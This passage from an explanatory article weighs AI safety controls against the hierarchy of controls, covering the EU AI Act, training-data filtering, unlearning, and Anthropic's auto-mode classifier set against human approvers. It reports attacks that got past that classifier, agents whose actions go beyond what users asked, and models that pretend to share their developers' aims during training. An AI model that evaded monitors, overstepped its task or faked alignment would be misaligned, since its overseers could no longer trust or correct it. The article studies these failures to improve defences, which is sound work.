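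Neither order replaces the first question in NIOSH's hierarchy, which is whether the organisation needs the hazard at all. A clinic deciding between adding safeguards to a chatbot and retraining it may overlook the option of having a nurse answer the phone instead.

### Design first in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act puts a ranking similar to Guide 51's into law. Article 9 requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems to manage the risks of those systems. Providers are organisations that develop AI systems, or have them developed, and put them on the market under their own name. According to the National Law Review, high-risk systems include those used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure.

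The text on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, which includes the amendments of July 2026, sets out three kinds of measure:

1. Providers must eliminate or reduce risks through design and development, "in as far as technically feasible".
2. Where appropriate, they must adopt mitigation and control measures for risks that they cannot eliminate.
3. They must give the organisations that use the system the required information and, where appropriate, training.

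The article's wording creates a hierarchy, though it does not use the term, because the second kind of measure is for risks that remain after the first. Providers owe users information however well they have designed the system, so information is more than a last resort. Providers must also judge the remaining risk from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, to be acceptable. In judging this, they must consider how much users are likely to know, which discourages them from relying on a manual that only an expert could follow.

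Under Article 9, the duty to design out risks covers only those that providers can "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate through design, development or technical information. Providers must reduce these risks as far as "technically feasible", whereas the Commission's original proposal said "as far as possible". Neither phrase mentions cost, but providers may well argue that an expensive redesign is unreasonable, much as employers argued against ventilation when respirators were cheaper.

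Article 9 also does not resolve the disagreement between York and Ziosi et al., because it ranks design above warnings without specifying which part of an AI system the provider should redesign. A provider could filter the training data or build a hard limit into the software around the model, and could describe either as "adequate design and development".

These rules were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them. Leaseurope, which represents the European leasing industry, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products.

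The detailed guidance is also unfinished. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are preparing a standard, prEN 18228, to help providers meet the Act's requirements on risk management. The draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), has a clause headed "Hierarchy of risk control" and another on how to apply it. It takes its definitions of hazard and risk from Guide 51, but widens "harm" to include interference with fundamental rights, such as privacy. This extends the product-safety method well beyond physical hazards such as saw blades. As the Indian loan applications showed, a developer can remove an obvious source of discrimination from a system without ending the discrimination.

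CEN and CENELEC sent the draft out for comment in May 2026, and DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) lists a German consultation from 11 September to 11 November. iTeh Standards' catalogue entry, *AI Risk Management*, gives a publication date of 30 March 2027, about eight months before the first high-risk rules apply. Authorities will presume that a provider who follows the published standard meets the requirements it covers, but only if the EU also cites the standard in its Official Journal.

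CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional measure to speed up AI standards, under which a draft that receives a positive response in consultation can skip the final vote. Comments from the consultation are then held for the next version. If this happens with prEN 18228, objections to its hierarchy will not change the first edition. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more openness about how the standards bodies work, according to her office's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

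### Lists without a ranking

Two other well-known frameworks, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* and a taxonomy of mitigations from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), list measures without ranking them. Ziosi and colleagues cite the *International AI Safety Report* as an effort to map existing consensus on AI risks and safety practices. Such a map can include measures that experts agree are worth using even when they disagree about which works best.

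An unranked list is useful for finding gaps. For example, a developer who has concentrated on training data may notice that nobody is responsible for incident reports. Leaving the measures unranked also avoids claims about effectiveness that the evidence cannot support, which matters when a new attack can quickly weaken a measure that looked strong.

But the list doesn't rank removing a dangerous tool above writing a better warning about it, so it does nothing to prevent the mistake Schwab described, counting weak measures as strong ones. A risk manager can use an unranked list to collect options, then use one of the rankings to choose among them.

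## Checking whether higher-ranked controls protect better

The hierarchy helps a risk manager choose between controls only if higher-ranked ones do protect better. The ideal test would apply controls from several levels to the same AI system and count the harm that remains. AI research has not yet done this. Most studies cover one or two kinds of control, and they count test answers or simulated accidents, whereas Dyreborg and colleagues could count injuries.

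### Removing knowledge at the source

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether excluding text about dangerous biology from a language model's training data keeps that knowledge out of the model, even if someone later tries to add it through further training. This matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, because the developer cannot recall them or make users keep a filter in place.

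O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, or pieces of words. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. One was trained on the unfiltered data. For the others, a program marked a document as suspect if it contained at least two keywords from a list of biological terms. The strictest filter removed every suspect document, 8 to 9 percent of the total. A milder filter used a small trained classifier to put harmless documents back in the last stage of training. The filtering took less than 1 percent as much computing power as the training.

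The test consisted of multiple-choice questions on subjects such as virology. The facts are harmless but stand in for knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. Always picking the longest answer scores 46 percent on the standard version, so O'Brien and colleagues dropped the questions that other models could answer correctly from the options alone. They also ran a version that hid the options. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not measurably drop.

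The filtered models also resisted 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. That is more than ten times as much as the best methods for changing a finished model could withstand. Without tampering, those methods performed about as well as filtering, and slightly better on the ordinary multiple-choice questions. Removing the text therefore helped mainly by making the protection harder to undo, which fits the reasoning behind the hierarchy.

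The models were small, and O'Brien and colleagues had not trained them to hold conversations or use tools. The filtered models answered well when given a passage that contained the answer, so a filtered model with a search tool may recover much of what its developer removed. As in the PocketOS accident, the boundary has to include what the system can access. Combining filtering with changes to the trained model gave more protection against supplied passages, but no combination withstood every attack in the study.

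The Chinese company Moonshot tried removal on a far larger model. It cut cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with about 3 trillion parameters that it released in October 2026. InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026) reports that Moonshot removed the material both from the text and from the practice environments in which the model learns by trial and error. The results, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, come from Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws:

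| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3, its predecessor | 33.3% |

The filtering doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent. But the released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as its predecessor, so the hazard grew. This is closer to substitution than to elimination, because Moonshot replaced a very capable hacking tool with a somewhat less capable one.

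The likely reason is that Moonshot wanted to keep the model's general programming skill, and a programmer who can find a flaw in order to fix it has much of the skill needed to exploit it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most capable models, says in its report on safety measures for such models that a model can combine harmless pieces of training data into a dangerous ability. It adds that removing all the relevant data would make the model much less useful. Much of the hazard is therefore essential, in Wayne's terms.

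Filtering out individual tokens instead of whole documents might discard less good data. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) proposes this because unwanted passages often appear in otherwise harmless documents.

### Why facts filter out better than tendencies

Filtering has worked less well against toxic language. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) found that removing toxic text made a model less likely to produce such language, but also worse at recognising it. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) describes an experiment that added posts from the forum 4chan to the training data. Models trained on more toxic text initially produced more toxic output, but became less toxic than the others once the researchers steered them all away from toxicity. The researchers' explanation is that these models had a clearer internal representation of toxicity,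 which made it easier to suppress.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that biology was different because it depends on precise facts, such as the details of a laboratory procedure. Each of these facts appears in a small share of documents, and a model that has not read them can't easily work it out from the rest. A tendency doesn't require precise knowledge, since a model can insult someone with ordinary words and can try to help with a harmful request even if it doesn't know the answer. This is still a hypothesis, but it accounts for both sets of results.

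It also limits how far the data-first order that Ziosi and colleagues propose can apply. The online shop's mail agent deletes the wrong record because it misreads a letter or acts too hastily. It did not learn to do this from a particular set of documents, so a developer could not fix the problem by removing documents from the training data.

### Changing a finished model

Measures applied to a model after its main training have a poorer record. The Frontier Model Forum warns that reversing unlearning may take only modest effort, and that a model may use related knowledge to reconstruct what was removed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, describes safety training as fragile and gives this as a reason to filter the training data instead.

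According to the Forum, developers currently rely more on measures they apply once a model is in use, because they can implement and assess these more reliably. McDermid and colleagues at York preferred barriers outside the model for much the same reason. The evidence on unlearning supports this preference, at least where the developer keeps the model on its own computers and can keep the barrier in place.

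### An automated filter against human reviewers

Anthropic has compared an external filter with human approval on the same dangerous commands. Users of Claude Code, its agent that writes and runs software, used to approve each command by default. In August 2026 Anthropic began replacing this default with "auto mode", in which a trained classifier reviews each action and blocks risky ones.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which a research firm recruited 1,053 paid testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one approval request changed to a clearly dangerous command that would never run. Testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6 percent), while the filter blocked 937 of them (89 percent). Testers refused about 17 percent early in a session but only about 5 percent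 after fifty or more requests, while the filter's rate stayed the same.

The hierarchy predicts this result, and the decline over a session supports its explanation that administrative controls need continuing effort. But Anthropic was making the case for its own product, and the testers were not risking their own code. Evidence from ordinary use also fits the prediction. Users approve 97 percent of requests, and nearly half of those active on the command line had written a standing rule that allows practically any command. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may also have differed in other ways.

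The filter is a trained model, so it lacks the main advantage of the drone's stall protection. When the safety company Apollo Research attacked it with artificial cases, the filter missed 12 percent of them, and 7 percent after Anthropic improved it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. A stricter barrier is a sandbox, a closed environment in which the agent can do little damage. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but "high-maintenance", because someone has to configure the sandbox for each new ability.

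In a smaller experiment, reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, such as payments, messages and deletions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided whether to approve each action, and a second left the review to an AI model. A third wrote standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence, such as spending money or deleting something.

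The group with standing rules did worst, although the hierarchy would favour it because a "never" rule is an engineering control. It blocked a smaller share of the excessive actions than the group that decided on each action individually (by 20.1 percentage points) and the automated reviewer (by 14.5 points). Most participants used the rules as an approval step rather than a barrier, and 114 of their 140 rules were set to "ask", which sent the decision back to them. A person had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead under the rules.

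In Yan's study, the people asked to approve every action also did at least as well as the automated reviewer. They had only 18 decisions to make, all about everyday matters and in plain language, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among dozens of technical ones. How far an automated reviewer outperforms a person evidently depends on the number and clarity of the decisions, so a firm cannot assume that either study's percentages apply to its own reviewers.

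Asking reviewers how well they did is not enough to show whether their oversight works. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports on 36 people who oversaw AI agents at work on code. They ran tests and inspected the output, but often did not produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied widely. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) reports that most experiments on oversight use artificial tasks and indirect measures of success, which is a reason for caution about the whole field.

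### What organisations do after an incident

Records of real incidents offer another possible test. For *When AI Fails, What Works?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) collected 9,705 news articles about AI incidents from three public databases. An AI model extracted the measures mentioned in each article and found at least one in 6,893 articles. Popchanovska and colleagues extended MIT's taxonomy of mitigations, had the model sort the measures into its categories with up to five labels per article, and checked samples by hand.

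The result was 23,994 labels, of which 9,629 fell into categories that the original taxonomy lacked. MIT's researchers had built their taxonomy from published frameworks, which evidently leave out many of the things organisations do when they are in trouble. The four main additions are restricting or withdrawing a system, legal and regulatory action, financial measures such as compensation, and denying responsibility.

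Despite the paper's title, these data show how often the press reported a measure, not whether it worked. Denial is one of the categories, for example, and its frequency is not evidence that it protects people. A widely reported incident can also be counted many times. To measure effectiveness, researchers would have to follow similar systems after different responses and count how often the harm recurred. Even then they would struggle to separate the effects of each measure, because organisations often introduce several at once. After disturbing videos appeared on YouTube Kids, for example, YouTube removed channels, restricted videos by age, promised thousands of human reviewers and introduced automated detection.

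The incidents do show that elimination is a realistic option. Air Canada suspended its chatbot after having to honour a refund policy that the chatbot had invented, at a direct cost of US$482.

### Layers with a shared weakness

Because no control stops everything, developers usually combine several as layers of protection, so that one can stop what another misses. An extra layer adds less protection if it fails in the same cases as the others. A common-mode failure occurs when several controls fail at once from a shared cause.

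Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten safety techniques that each fail with a probability of 0.1. If the failures are independent, the probability that all ten fail is 0.1 to the tenth power, or one in ten billion. If the techniques always fail in the same circumstances, the probability is 0.1, so using all ten is no safer than using one.

Dung and Mai then compared seven alignment methods, which aim to make AI systems behave as intended, against seven conditions under which they might fail. Three of the methods fit easily into the way companies train models today: learning from human ratings, learning from another AI's ratings, and having a weaker supervisor train a stronger model. They share almost all their weaknesses. For instance, each may fail if a model learns early to pretend that it shares its developers' aims. Six of the seven methods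 may fail if a model behaves well in training but has learned the wrong lesson and applies it in new situations.

Other pairs complement each other better. In "debate", two AI systems argue before a human judge, which could expose a model that is only pretending. "Representation engineering" adjusts a model's internal activity and does not depend on a judge who can tell good answers from bad. Dung and Mai reached these judgements by reasoning from the literature rather than measuring, and call them exploratory. They also left out monitoring and other external controls, which may well fail for different reasons.

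The hierarchy ranks each control separately, so it does not account for Dung and Mai's point that safety techniques can fail together. They recommend that researchers often favour a technique with unusual weaknesses over a more reliable one that fails along with the rest. By the same logic, a firm that already has one strong control may gain more from a weaker one at another level than from a second strong one that fails in the same cases.

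In Anthropic's experiment, the filter and the testers tended to miss the same commands. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the filter missed, about 5 percent, compared with about 15 percent of those it blocked. Some commands presumably looked harmless to both. Of the 1,053 commands, 110 would have passed both checks, compared with about 100 if the failures had been independent. The difference is small only because the testers caught so few commands overall. As a backup to the filter, they were about a third as effective as their overall catch rate suggests.

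### One hundred wrong deletions

Suppose the online shop's agent would wrongly delete 100 records a month if nothing stopped it. A code check compares each request with the customer's record and stops 90 percent of the errors, which leaves 10. An employee then reviews the requests that pass and catches 80 percent of the remaining errors. If the two checks fail independently, 2 wrong deletions a month get through (100 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 2).

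Now suppose that some records contain the wrong email address, perhaps because someone confused two customers with the same name. When one of them asks for erasure, the code finds that the address on the request matches the other's record and allows the deletion. The employee opens the same record, sees the same match and approves. If all 10 remaining errors arise this way, the employee catches none and 10 records are lost. If half do, the employee misses those 5 and 1 of the other 5, so 6 records are lost.

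A third check that reads the same record would not help. The shop would do better to have the employee confirm the order number with the customer, whose answer doesn't depend on the record. It should also test the two checks together. The Frontier Model Forum notes that testing controls one at a time helps locate a weak component, while testing them in combination can reveal problems among controls that each work properly alone. The 80 percent figure is probably optimistic too. If the employee caught errors at the same rate as Anthropic's testers, they would stop only one or two of the 10, even if the records were correct.

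Removing the delete function prevents the agent from deleting records wrongly, but staff then have to do the work and can make mistakes too. If they handle 1,000 requests a month and get one in 200 wrong, they delete 5 records wrongly, more than the 2 that would pass two independent checks. Faulty records would also mislead staff, so the shop has to correct those whichever level of control it chooses. The stronger reason to remove the function is that it limits the worst accident. Employees who can only delete one customer at a time through a form can't do as much damage as quickly as an agent, which can repeat one mistake across thousands of records in minutes.
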